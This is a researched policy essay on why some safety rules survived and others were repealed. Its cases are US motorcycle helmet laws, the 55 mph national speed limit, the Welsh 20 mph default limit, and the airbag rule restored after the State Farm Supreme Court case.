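In Lynn's Virginia survey, 81 per cent of 205 motorcyclists and 92 per cent of 1,519 other people favoured the state's helmet law. Polls in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin also found majorities in favour, though smaller ones among riders, at 55 and 62 per cent. In Utah, by contrast, only 29 per cent of riders wanted a law that applied at all speeds, though three quarters supported the state's rule for speeds above 35 miles per hour.

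National opinion in the 1970s is less clear. Reason's *Freedom Riders* (2005), a libertarian magazine's sympathetic account of the riders, cites a 1978 Harris poll in which 57 per cent of Americans said motorcyclists should be free to ride without helmets. By 2001, Harris found 81 per cent in favour of requiring helmets. So the riders clearly prevailed against majority opinion in the second wave. In the first wave they did so in some states, but perhaps not nationally.

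Lynn asked the highway safety office in each state that had repealed its helmet law why the repeal had happened. All of them cited the lobby against the law. These officials had been on the losing side and might have preferred to blame a pressure group rather than their own arguments, but the riders describe their campaign in much the same way.

The best-known group is ABATE, which the staff of the magazine Easyriders founded in 1971 as the American Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments. Many state chapters have since adopted milder names with the same initials. Its members packed committee hearings, wrote letters, visited legislators and rode to state capitals by the thousands. Florida's members used to ride into Tallahassee bareheaded, with a police escort arranged in advance, and put on helmets to ride out. Members also campaigned for politicians who supported them and against those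 who did not. In 1990, another riders' group persuaded Minnesota's governor to promise to veto any helmet law for adults.

By the 2000s these groups had professional staff. Cherry (2010), in *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*, reports that ABATE had 7,000 members in the state, a full-time lobbyist and an annual lobbying day. About 755,000 Pennsylvanians were licensed to ride a motorcycle, and roughly 8.2 million were licensed to drive. Cherry, a trauma surgeon, argues that legislators ran little risk by siding with the riders, because few car drivers would change their vote over helmets, while supporting the law could bring a determined opponent into a legislator's district. The 92 per cent in Virginia and the 81 per cent in the Harris poll measured people's opinions, but not how many would act on them.

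The American Motorcyclist Association, a larger and more moderate body, encourages riders to wear helmets and requires them in the races it sanctions. It accepts helmet laws for minors but opposes them for adults. Manufacturers also recommended helmets, but their trade association took no position on helmet laws. Chuck Hurley, a veteran safety campaigner, told Reason that the companies were "cowed into silence" by their customers. That left doctors, insurers and government officials to defend the laws.

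The riders had tried the courts first and lost almost everywhere. By Lynn's count, the highest courts of 27 states had considered helmet laws, and she names Illinois as the only one to strike a law down. In a 1972 case from Massachusetts, a federal court held that the public had a stake in the risk because "society picks the person up off the highways" and then pays for the hospital. These rulings established that states could require helmets, but they gave legislators no reason to keep requiring them.

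In the legislatures, some groups argued that helmets were dangerous as well as oppressive. They claimed that helmets blocked sight and hearing, broke necks and caused ear callouses that could turn into cancer. The neck injury claim had some basis in a 1969 New York study, in which neck injuries rose from 4 to 14 after the state passed its law. But the numbers were tiny, the researchers did not know whether the injured riders had been wearing helmets, and no other study that Lynn reviewed found such an increase. A full helmet reduces the horizontal field of view by less than 3 per cent. The officials whom Lynn interviewed thought that these claims had not convinced legislators, but had created enough doubt to give them an excuse to side with the groups.

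Most of the campaign rested on freedom, an argument that Jones and Bayer think supporters of the laws never properly answered. Supporters talked about hospital bills when their real aim was to protect riders, and Jones and Bayer call their failure to defend paternalism openly "an all but fatal limitation." The insurance conditions exposed a weakness in the cost argument, because a legislator could say that the public no longer had to pay once a rider had bought $10,000 of cover. According to IIHS, treating a motorcyclist admitted to hospital with a head injury in Florida cost almost $40,000 on average after the change. Still, nobody has shown that a more openly paternalistic case would have won. Jeffords conceded the argument about costs at the 1989 hearing but still opposed the bill on principle.

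### What repeal did to helmet use and deaths

When states stopped requiring helmets, many riders stopped wearing them. In roadside observations that NHTSA arranged in Colorado, Kansas and South Dakota, helmet use fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 60 per cent. Among riders who crashed, it fell from about 94 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

Motorcycle deaths rose 46 per cent, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979. Some of this came from growth in motorcycling, but deaths per 10,000 registered motorcycles also rose, from 6.7 to 9.1. But the national totals include the states that kept their laws, so they do not isolate the effect of repeal.

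*The repeal of helmet use laws and increased motorcyclist mortality* (Watson, Zador and Wilks, 1980) used monthly deaths in every state from 1975 to 1978, when 24 states repealed or weakened their laws. It compared each of these states with others in the same region whose laws had not changed, so that regional factors such as the weather or the price of petrol would affect both. Deaths typically rose by almost 40 per cent after a state changed its law. The comparison was good for its time, but it did not account for miles ridden, so some of the increase may have come from people riding more once they could do so without a helmet.

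The second wave produced a series of studies of individual states, which IIHS has collected:

| State | Change in law | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Extended to all riders, 1989 | −12% |
| California | Adopted, 1992 | −38% |
| Arkansas | Narrowed, 1997 | +21% |
| Texas | Narrowed, 1997 | +31% |
| Kentucky | Narrowed, 1998 | +50% |
| Louisiana | Narrowed, 1999 | +100% |
| Florida | Narrowed, 2000 | +25% per registered motorcycle |
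| Michigan | Narrowed, 2012 | No change |

Deaths rose fairly consistently after the helmet laws changed, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise the changes caused. Motorcycling was growing quickly across the United States in these years, and motorcycle deaths more than doubled nationally between 1997 and 2005. The rise in deaths in Kentucky or Louisiana therefore includes some that would have happened under the old law.

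The estimated effect of narrowing Florida's helmet law depends on the method. NHTSA found that the state's deaths per registered motorcycle were 21 per cent higher in 2001 and 2002 than in 1998 and 1999. Reason pointed out that the national rate had risen by 13 per cent over the same period, which would leave an excess of only about 7 per cent. That adjustment is probably too large, because the national figure includes Florida and other states that had recently narrowed their laws.

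*Born to Be Wild* (Stolzenberg and D'Alessio, 2003) found no clear effect from the change to Florida's helmet law. They used monthly crash records from 1986 to 2001 to compare riders aged 21 and over, whom the change exempted, with younger riders, whom it did not. Among the older group, fatal crashes rose from an average of 6.25 to 6.94 a month per 100,000 registered motorcycles, which their model could not distinguish from random variation. The comparison with younger riders is a strength of the study. But they had only 18 months of data after the change, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect, and the increase they dismissed was 11 per cent. Serious injuries among younger riders also fell by two thirds in their data. They could not explain this fall, and it raises doubts about the injury records.

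Deaths did not change after Michigan relaxed its helmet law, but head injuries and brain surgery became more common. The average insurance payment for an injured motorcyclist rose by 40 per cent.

Critics accept that helmets save lives but call the effect of the laws modest. Reason's *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives, but Not Very Many* discusses an analysis of all 50 states from 1975 to 2004, which controlled for alcohol consumption, weather, the age of the population and other traffic laws. Laws covering all riders were associated with a death rate 11 per cent lower than having no law. In states that had recently dropped such laws, the rate was 12 per cent higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected. They estimated that extending the laws to every state would have prevented 135 deaths in 2004, or a handful in each state that lacked such a law. Reason also notes that this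 analysis, like most others, had no data on miles ridden.

*The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States* (Teoh, 2025) gives a much larger total. Teoh, a researcher at IIHS, estimated that more than 22,000 of the motorcyclists who died between 1976 and 2022 would have lived if helmet use everywhere had matched that in states with full laws. That is about 11 per cent of all motorcyclist deaths in the period, or roughly 470 a year. Some of the gap may arise because Teoh worked from the protection a helmet gives in a crash, whereas the 50-state analysis was based on changes in death rates. Both estimates imply that the laws prevent a minority of motorcycle deaths.

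An effect of this size is large for a single traffic rule but easy to miss within one state. NHTSA's figures implied that a full helmet law in Minnesota would save about a dozen people a year. A spokesman for the state's riders said in 1992 that the issue involved "an insignificant amount of carnage." Legislators may have made a similar calculation when they weighed a dozen unidentified lives against thousands of protesters outside.

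### Why laws for young riders do little

The 50-state analysis found that death rates in states with helmet laws for young riders only were not statistically different from those in states with no law. One reason is that most riders who crash are too old for these laws to cover. Lynn found that the majority were over 20, mostly between 20 and 30. Inexperience mattered more than age, and many riders who crashed were new to the motorcycle they were riding.

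Helmet laws that cover only minors are also hard to enforce, because a police officer can see from a distance that a rider has no helmet but not whether the rider is 17 or 22. In states with such laws, fewer than 40 per cent of the minors who died in crashes were wearing a helmet. Narrowing a law therefore weakened it even for the people it still covered. It gave up most of the law's benefit, although legislators saw it as a compromise between freedom and safety.

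Full laws still increase helmet use, though by less than they used to. In 2007, 97 per cent of riders wore helmets in states with full laws, compared with 50 per cent in other states. By 2023 the figures were 94 and 72 per cent. Riders without helmets are over-represented among those killed. According to the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), 48 per cent of the motorcyclists killed in 2024 in states without full laws were not wearing helmets, compared with 11 per cent in states with them.

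### Why the British rule lasted

Britain also made helmets compulsory over riders' objections, and has never repealed the requirement. Ministers waited until 1973 to use the power Parliament had granted in 1962. Officials expected trouble, and one civil servant advised against a press conference because the announcement would "stir up enough hornets" without one.

Weston describes a loud but small protest. About thirteen MPs attacked the rule as an infringement of liberty, but they could do little to block it because the power to make it already existed. Outside Parliament, the motorcyclist Fred Hill was repeatedly fined for riding without a helmet and refused on principle to pay. Sikh riders, who wear turbans as a religious practice, also refused to pay fines and petitioned for an exemption. The MPs who spoke for personal freedom did not take up their case, but the Sikh riders won an exemption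 three years later.

The exemption for turban wearers helped the helmet rule in a way that the American age limits did not. It met one group's specific and serious objection, and it barely affected enforcement, since police officers can see whether a rider is wearing a turban.

Custom may have helped too. About 70 per cent of British motorcyclists already wore helmets in 1962, so the rule changed the habits of a minority. The comparable figures were 61 per cent in California and 37 per cent in Illinois, two American states without helmet laws. Weston adds that the same power would probably have met much stronger opposition in the 1970s.

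The more important difference seems to be where each rule came from. British ministers chose theirs, and opponents had to persuade one national government to change it. Most American states passed helmet laws only after the federal government threatened to withhold highway money, so many legislators had never been committed to them. The riders could then campaign in dozens of states, return every year after a defeat, and cite each victory in the next state, as Pennsylvania's campaigners did with victories in five earlier states. Both waves of American repeals followed the removal of a federal penalty, which fits this explanation.

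Seventeen states still require every rider to wear a helmet, however, decades after Congress stopped penalising states that do not. One is Virginia, where Lynn advised the legislature in 1978 to leave the law unchanged.

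## The national speed limit and the loss of its original reason

The national speed limit stayed in force after the fuel shortage that prompted it had ended. Supporters then defended it as a way to save lives, although that was not its original purpose.

### A fuel rule that reduced deaths

Before the national speed limit, the states set their own limits except during the Second World War, when the federal government ordered a limit of 35 miles per hour (mph) to save rubber and petrol. State engineers usually chose a speed that 85 per cent of drivers already kept to, so most people complied without slowing down.

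During the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act of 1974, which set a maximum speed limit of 55 mph. The federal government had no direct power over speed limits on state roads, so Congress made federal funding conditional on adopting the limit, as it had done with motorcycle helmet laws. By March 1974 every state had complied.

According to the Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a review that Congress requested, the average speed on rural interstates fell from 65 mph in 1973 to below 58 in 1974. The share of drivers exceeding 65 mph there fell from 50 to 9 per cent. Road deaths nationwide fell from 55,511 to 46,402, a drop unprecedented in peacetime.

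The speed limit caused only part of the fall in deaths. People also drove less because fuel was short and the economy was weak, and cars, roads and emergency care were improving. After comparing many earlier studies, the board's committee credited the limit with preventing 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in 1974, between a third and just over half of the fall, but said nobody could establish an exact number.

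Congress had meant the limit to be temporary but made it permanent in 1975 because deaths had dropped. By 1983 the limit was saving less than 2 per cent of the fuel used on highways, and the committee estimated that it was also saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year. Americans spent about a billion extra hours on the road as a result, or seven hours per driver, which was roughly one year of extra driving for each year of life gained.

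### A design that suited the old purpose

A single limit made sense for saving fuel, because cars burn more at high speed on any road, but the danger of speeding varies much more from road to road. Rural interstates have several lanes, wide medians and no crossings. In 1982 they carried 19 per cent of the traffic on 55 mph roads but had 9 per cent of the deaths. The Transportation Research Board committee calculated that saving a life there added about four times as much travel time as on the other 55 mph roads.

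The federal test of whether states were enforcing the limit had a similar fault. It measured the share of drivers above 55 mph, so a car at 56 counted the same as one at 80. Police could improve their state's score most easily by patrolling the interstates, where each officer could slow the most drivers. The committee found that patrols spent 29 per cent of their hours on rural interstates. Delaware's state police reported putting about 60 per cent of their enforcement effort into 3.6 per cent of the state's highways during one speed limit project. In the first eight months of 1980, fatal accidents on Delaware's other roads rose by 24 per cent.

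The committee proposed a points system that would give more weight to very high speeds and could do the same for dangerous roads. This would have turned a fuel rule into a safety rule. Laws that regulate AI models above a fixed amount of training computation could need a similar correction if that amount stops being a good indicator of danger.

### How drivers and states avoided the limit

In a 1982 Gallup poll, 76 per cent of Americans supported the 55 mph limit, but the next year almost three quarters of drivers on rural interstates exceeded it. The Transportation Research Board committee suggested that many supporters thought 60 was close enough. In an earlier survey, only 18 per cent wanted the police to start issuing tickets at 55. The committee also pointed out that supporters drove less. In a 1980 survey, 89 per cent of people who drove under 2,000 miles a year favoured the limit,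 compared with 54 per cent of those who drove over 30,000. The burden therefore fell mostly on people who drove the most, such as travelling salesmen and independent truckers.

At first Congress only required governors to certify that their states were enforcing the limit. In 1978 it capped the share of drivers exceeding 55 mph, starting at 70 per cent in 1979 and falling to 30 per cent by 1983. States that exceeded the cap could lose up to 10 per cent of some of their highway funds. In 1981 Congress cancelled the later reductions and left the cap at 50 per cent.

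Most states could not meet even that standard. In 1983 more than half of drivers exceeded the limit in 37 states, but federal officials allowed states to adjust their figures, and all 37 then passed the test. The most popular adjustment, which came from California, counted only half of the drivers travelling between 55 and 60 mph as speeding, to allow for faulty speedometers and sampling error. This reduced California's reported share of speeding drivers in 1980 from 61.7 to 44.5 per cent. Speedometers that read too low led some drivers to speed by accident, but the formula ignored those that read too high. The committee complained of "liberal adjustments of dubious statistical merit", which spared the federal government from having to penalise any state.

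The committee listed ten states that had also weakened their penalties, some by making the fines trivial. Nevada charged drivers a $5 "energy-wasting fee", or $15 with court costs, for speeds up to 70 mph. The fee's name still reflected the law's original purpose of saving fuel. Oklahoma and South Dakota kept minor violations from insurers, who might otherwise have raised the driver's premiums.

The token fines probably reflected resistance more than they caused speeding, because the committee found no significant correlation between a state's penalties and the share of its drivers who sped on interstates. Many low-penalty states issued more tickets per mile driven than other states. The federal threat also targeted the wrong agencies, since highway patrols enforced the limit but state transport departments would have lost the money.

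### The relaxation of 1987 and the repeal of 1995

The committee wanted to keep the 55 mph limit on most roads but could not agree about rural interstates. It estimated that allowing 60 or 65 mph on all of them might cause about 500 more deaths a year. Some members thought drivers would come to ignore the whole law unless Congress relaxed it. Others feared that higher speeds on interstates would spread to other roads.

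Several state legislatures had already called for repeal. They could argue that speed limits were traditionally a state matter and that the fuel emergency was over. Many highway patrol chiefs wanted to move officers from the interstates to more dangerous roads. In April 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) attributes this decision to the national limit's growing unpopularity. Thirty-eight states raised the limit by the end of 1987, and two more followed in 1988.

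This did not end the complaints. In 1990 the International Association of Chiefs of Police told a House subcommittee that states with good compliance figures often achieved them by neglecting drunk driving and drugs. The association said that police lost safety funds if they did not comply.

The new Republican-controlled Congress abolished the national limit, effective December 8, 1995. Within a year, 13 states had raised the limit on rural interstates to 70 mph and 10 had raised it to 75.

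The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, makes the case for repeal in *Foundation Study Shows* (1999). It argues that driving is safest when limits match the speeds most people naturally choose, and it accuses insurers of profiting from speeding tickets by charging higher premiums. According to the association, NHTSA and others warned in 1995 that higher limits would kill 6,400 more people a year.

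Road deaths rose by far less than the warning predicted, from 41,817 in 1995 to 42,065 in 1996 and 42,013 in 1997. Even researchers who attribute many deaths to the repeal estimate roughly 1,250 a year over the first decade, about a fifth of the number in the warning. If the association reported the warning correctly, the limit's defenders had exaggerated a real danger. In 1999 the association's president was able to call "speed kills" a myth.

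### The dispute over deaths

Early studies of the 1987 change mostly examined the rural interstates themselves. Those that Farmer cites as evidence of harm found that deaths or fatal crashes there rose by 15 to 22 per cent.

Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, argued that such studies were wrong to cover only interstates. A higher limit could attract drivers to the interstates from more dangerous country roads and free the police to work elsewhere. Either change would prevent deaths that a study of interstates would not count. Lave and Elias therefore measured deaths per mile driven on all roads in each state.

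They first compared states that raised the limit with states that did not. Between 1986 and 1988 the death rate fell by 6.2 per cent in the former and 2.6 per cent in the latter, a relative improvement of 3.6 per cent. They then modelled monthly death rates from 1976 to 1990, allowing for unemployment, seat belt laws and long-term trends. The higher limit was associated with an average fall of 3.4 per cent when they estimated each state separately, and 5.1 per cent when they assumed the same effect in every state.

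The evidence that the higher limit saved lives is weaker than these figures suggest. When Lave and Elias modelled the number of deaths instead of the rate, they found no discernible effect. That model had no direct measure of miles driven, so growing traffic could have hidden a benefit. But the rate could also have fallen because people drove extra miles on safe interstates, even if no fewer people died. In the simple comparison, the states that raised the limit gained their whole advantage in 1987, when the higher limit applied for only part of the year. In 1988 their death rate fell more slowly than the other states' rate.

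Grabowski and Morrisey (2007) used data from 1982 to 2002 to test directly whether repeal had diverted traffic from other rural roads to rural interstates. They found a large increase in deaths on rural interstates after repeal and very little sign that driving or deaths had fallen on the other roads.

Three other studies covered the repeal. *Changes in motor vehicle occupant fatalities* (Farmer, Retting and Lund, 1999) compared 24 states that raised their interstate limits with seven that did not. *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) modelled deaths on each type of road from 1995 to 2005. Farmer later compared each state's death rate with its highest speed limit from 1993 to 2017, allowing for unemployment, seat belt use, the share of young people and the general trend.

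| Study | Change in limits | Roads covered | Estimated change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lave and Elias | 65 mph allowed, 1987 | All roads | −3.4 to −5.1% per mile driven |
| Grabowski and Morrisey | Repeal, 1995 | Rural interstates | +36 to 37% |
| Farmer and colleagues | Repeal, 1995 | Interstates | +15%, or +17% per mile driven |
| Friedman and colleagues | Repeal, 1995 | Rural interstates | +9.1% |
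| Friedman and colleagues | Repeal, 1995 | All roads | +3.2% |
| Farmer | Each 5 mph, 1993–2017 | Interstates and freeways | +8.5% per mile driven |
| Farmer | Each 5 mph, 1993–2017 | Other roads | +2.8% per mile driven |

Friedman and colleagues attributed 12,545 deaths over the decade to higher limits, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8,739 to 16,352. Farmer attributed 36,760 deaths to them over 25 years, almost two thirds of them on roads other than interstates and freeways. The estimate for those other roads is less reliable because Farmer used the highest limit anywhere in a state, usually the interstate limit, and did not measure changes to the limits on slower roads. The total for interstates and freeways alone is 13,638.

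Most of the evidence suggests that deaths on the interstates increased, though estimates of the increase on rural interstates alone range from 9 to 37 per cent. The statewide effect is smaller and harder to measure.

### Why single roads and whole states give different answers

A statewide study captures effects that shift from one type of road to another, which a study of a single type misses, but it makes a change on any one type harder to detect. In 1982 fewer than 2,000 people died on rural interstates, out of about 44,000 on all American roads. If deaths on rural interstates rose by a fifth, the national total would rise by less than 1 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which also employed Farmer, made this objection to Lave and Elias in 1992.

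The choice of measure, total deaths or deaths per mile, also matters. If a higher limit encourages people to drive more on the safest roads, total deaths can rise while deaths per mile fall.

This made the limit politically hard to defend. Supporters could cite deaths on interstates, but opponents could cite improved statewide rates, as the National Motorists Association did in 1999. It compared death rates on all roads in 1995 and 1997 and found that they had fallen by about 5 per cent both in states that raised their limits and in states that did not. Comparing two single years could easily miss an effect of 3 per cent, but the result was simple to explain. The original argument for the limit had not needed statistics, because drivers in 1974 could see the queues at petrol stations.

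### The 20 mph limit in Wales

Wales introduced a speed limit for safety from the start. On September 17, 2023 the default limit fell from 30 to 20 mph on restricted roads, which are those with street lights no more than 200 yards apart. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that the share of roads with a 20 mph limit rose from 2 to 37 per cent. (The Senedd is the Welsh Parliament.)

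The Labour government had prepared the change for four years, with a public consultation and a trial in eight communities. Davies (2026), in *20mph and all that*, recalls that the limit was a relatively popular promise when Labour campaigned on it in 2021. After it took effect, more than 469,000 people signed a petition to rescind it, a record for the Senedd, in a country of about three million. Herald.Wales cites a 2024 YouGov survey in which 72 per cent of people opposed the limit and around 40 per cent of drivers admitted they often broke it.

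The government kept the default but issued new guidance, and in 2025 councils began returning some roads to 30 mph. The council on the island of Ynys Môn considered 25 such proposals and approved 22. Ceredigion's council reviewed its roads and kept the existing limits.

Road Safety GB's *Wales’ default 20mph continues to lead to fall in casualties* (2025) reports that casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 25 per cent, from 3,520 in the 18 months before the change to 2,638 in the 18 months after. Casualties on 40 mph roads fell by 2 per cent. A campaign group, 20's Plenty for Us, highlighted the figures. Official statistics combine 20 and 30 mph roads, so moving a road from one limit to the other does not distort the comparison.

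Collisions in Wales had been declining for a decade, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but a comparison with the rest of Britain suggests that most of it would not have. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 22.5 per cent in Wales and 4.7 per cent in England, and rose by 1.5 per cent in Scotland, according to a Senedd report cited by Highways Magazine.

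The latest figures are lower still. Nation.Cymru's *Casualties on Wales’ 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (2026) reports 378 casualties from April to June 2026, compared with 584 in the same months of 2023. These numbers are provisional, and single quarters fluctuate. Transport for Wales, which monitors the policy, says a robust verdict needs at least three years of collision data.

Drivers and their passengers have benefited most. About 400 fewer of them were killed or injured on these roads in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026). Public debate has mostly treated the limit as a burden imposed on drivers to protect pedestrians.

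Labour lost the Senedd election in May 2026, and commentators often name the speed limit as one of the reasons. Davies, who had campaigned for the limit as a Labour politician, blames the party for failing to defend a policy that worked. The new government, led by the nationalist party Plaid Cymru, has kept the limit. That autumn the right-wing party Reform proposed scrapping the 20mph default, but the Senedd rejected the proposal by 51 votes to 37 (Bro Radio, *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*).

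As in the American argument, speakers in the debate disagreed about which roads to count. Reform's transport spokesman cited the 91 people killed on all Welsh roads in 2025. Labour's Vikki Howells replied that this total included roads with much higher limits and could not show how the 20 mph limit was working. The transport minister, Mark Hooper, said that casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads had fallen by 23 per cent since the change.

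Howells's reply is stronger than the equivalent defence of the American limit, because the Welsh figures cover a large share of the country's roads and the fall is too big to miss. Supporters of the Welsh limit could also defend it for the reason the government introduced it. The exemptions may also have helped, since councils could exempt the least popular roads one at a time, while Congress allowed no exceptions for 13 years and then exempted a whole class of road.

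Opinion polls would have been a poor guide to either outcome. Three quarters of Americans supported their limit after eight years, but Congress relaxed it five years later. Nearly three quarters of Welsh people opposed their limit in its first full year, but it has so far survived a change of government.

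## Why airbag and seat belt rules lasted

The American rule on passive restraints was rescinded in 1981, at its first change of government, and came back only because insurers sued. Yet by 1995 almost all new cars had airbags, and almost every state eventually required adults to wear seat belts. Carmakers had campaigned hard for the belt laws, hoping to escape the airbag rule.

### The 1977 rule and its rescission

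After Congress banned the interlock, NHTSA went back to passive restraints. Carmakers could now provide either airbags or automatic seat belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the occupant without buckling. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court opinion that later revived the rule, Byron White (1983) counted about 60 official notices in its history.

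In December 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended the requirement. He thought the devices were feasible but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed trying them first in up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, considered the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Manufacturers could choose which device to use. Congress could have vetoed the rule under the procedure it had created in 1974, but neither house did.

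In a 1978 Hart Research survey, Americans preferred automatic protection to forced belt use by two to one. Only a quarter of respondents said they wore belts all or most of the time, and the Transportation Research Board notes that infrequent users found them confining and uncomfortable. The preference suggests why an airbag rule could last when the interlock had not, since an airbag requires no action from the driver. But this preference did little to protect the rule at the time. In 1979 the House voted overwhelmingly to deny NHTSA money for any restraint standard that did not let buyers choose ordinary belts.

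Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 promising relief for carmakers, whose domestic sales had fallen by a quarter in two years. His Secretary of Transportation, Drew Lewis, first delayed the rule by a year, which the department estimated would lead to between 75 and 490 additional deaths. In October the new head of NHTSA, Raymond Peck, rescinded it.

Peck accepted that airbags saved lives, but he objected to the rule because of how carmakers planned to comply with it. In 1977 NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but by 1981 the companies intended to fit automatic belts in 99 per cent of them. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Peck concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion a year and might achieve almost nothing. He also feared that such a rule would turn the public against later safety measures.

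Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA before Peck, had already objected to this reasoning at a congressional hearing. She said it let carmakers decide the matter, because they could offer the worst possible device and then cite its unpopularity. Peck's senior staff also opposed the rescission, according to Albaum's interviews with them.

### The insurers' lawsuit

Insurers had a financial reason to defend the rule, because they paid for injuries that airbags might prevent. Allstate had led the industry's campaign for airbags for almost a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration. State Farm, which had been less committed, took over after its general counsel persuaded the chief executive by pointing to the public health benefits and the company's likely savings.

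The insurers also paid for research by William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, who estimated that abandoning the rule would cost the country a net $4.5 billion. NHTSA's analysis differed mainly in assuming that anywhere from 15 to 60 per cent of people would use automatic belts, whereas Nordhaus assumed 60 per cent.

State Farm refused to give discounts for airbags until it had claims data. NHTSA's lawyers used this against the company, saying the agency's uncertainty was no different. State Farm replied that it was sure claims would fall but could not yet say by how much.

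Insurers had also defended motorcycle helmet laws, but had mostly lost in state legislatures because riders turned up in greater numbers. A lawsuit suited insurers better because it required money, expert evidence and a legal flaw in the rescission, but not a large number of supporters.

### What the Supreme Court decided

White rejected the carmakers' argument that judges should review a rescission as leniently as a decision not to regulate. The 1966 vehicle safety law provided the same review for revoking a standard as for establishing one. An agency that withdraws a rule is also reversing its own earlier judgment about how best to carry out the law, so it has to supply a reasoned analysis for the change.

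Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". White listed four ways for an agency to fail this test:

1. It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It ignores an important aspect of the problem.
3. It gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it.
4. It reaches a conclusion too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of view.

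Judges may not replace the agency's policy with their own. They also may not invent reasons that the agency did not give.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed the test on airbags. If detachable belts were useless, the logical response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. The agency had not discussed this option at all. In court, the industry's lawyers offered reasons against it, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but White refused to consider reasons that NHTSA itself had not given.

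The justices split five to four on detachable belts. Surveys had found that 84 per cent of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts wore them, compared with 34 per cent in Rabbits with ordinary belts. NHTSA discounted this result because the automatic belts came with an interlock and the buyers were not typical. White accepted that this was a matter for the agency's expertise, but he said NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Unlike an ordinary belt, which has to be buckled on every trip, an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. He wrote that serious uncertainty could justify rescinding a rule, but that the agency had to explain why it acted before looking for more evidence.

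The same majority faulted NHTSA for dismissing automatic belts that could not be detached. The agency had grouped them with the interlock and predicted a similar public reaction. White saw no basis for the comparison, because these belts, unlike the interlock, did not stop a car from starting. An agency therefore cannot cite a backlash against one device as proof that the public will reject a different one.

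William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found NHTSA's explanation of detachable belts adequate. He added that the election of a new president was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reassess costs and benefits, within the limits set by Congress.

The Court sent the question back to NHTSA without ordering carmakers to install anything. The agency could still rescind the rule if it found better reasons, and could suspend it in the meantime.

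### How much force the ruling has now

Courts still require agencies to explain a change of policy, but the standard is lenient. In a 2009 case about broadcasting rules, Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that a change of policy faces no stricter test than a new policy. The agency has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it does not have to convince judges that the new policy is better. It must explain more fully when it contradicts its earlier factual findings or when people have relied on the old policy. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron’s Redux*, sums up the standard as "reasonable and reasonably explained."

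Lower courts have enforced this requirement against administrations of both parties. In June 2024 a federal appeals court overturned the Securities and Exchange Commission's rescission of rules for firms that advise shareholders how to vote. The rules came from the previous Republican administration, and the commission, then under a Democratic president, had withdrawn them without adequate explanation, Cooley PubCo (2024) reports. A year later the same court struck down part of a 2024 environmental regulation because it was badly explained, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s 2024 Fuel Economy Testing Standards Vacated on Appeal* (2025).

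In June 2026 a federal court in Washington ruled against the tax authorities, who had abruptly reversed their guidance on clean energy credits. Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* (2026) explains that taxpayers had already arranged projects, financing and contracts around the old guidance.

The Supreme Court has been more forgiving of agencies. In 2025 it considered whether the Food and Drug Administration had misled vaping companies by changing its requirements after they applied for approval. An appeals court had found that it did, but Justice Samuel Alito concluded that the agency had mostly not changed its position, Reason reports. The law firm Carlton Fields called the case a reminder that courts defer to agencies.

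The duty could weaken further. Bolinder thinks that State Farm set the right test but that Rehnquist applied it correctly to detachable belts. Pierce warns in *Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) that the Court may adopt the dissenters' view, partly because its six Republican-appointed justices emphasise the text of statutes. The 1981 rescission would still have failed under that view, because the dissenters agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it ignored airbags. An agency that considers the obvious alternatives and writes down its reasons would have a much better chance of getting a repeal upheld.

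Courts decide some cases without considering the agency's reasons for a rule. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) describes recent decisions that depended first on questions such as whether a court could review the agency's action. A new administration can also stop defending a rule that is already in court. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*, the Supreme Court set aside a ruling in June 2026 that had upheld Biden-era standards for gas appliances, which allowed the Trump administration to argue against the standards.

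*Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) notes that the Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor* that term. That 1935 precedent had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal by the president. Without it, more agencies are likely to change course after an election, and the duty to give reasons will apply to more reversals.

### The bargain of 1984

Elizabeth Dole, who had replaced Lewis early in 1983, had to decide what to do next. Her general counsel, James Burnley, later told Albaum that the Supreme Court had made it too hard for the department to rewrite its reasons and rescind the rule again. In her final decision, Dole also acknowledged that the ruling prevented rescission for the time being. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed regulations for the White House, disagreed and continued to argue for deregulation. The lawsuit is nevertheless the best documented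 cause of the rule's survival. Recovering car sales and Dole's desire for more airbags on the road probably helped too.

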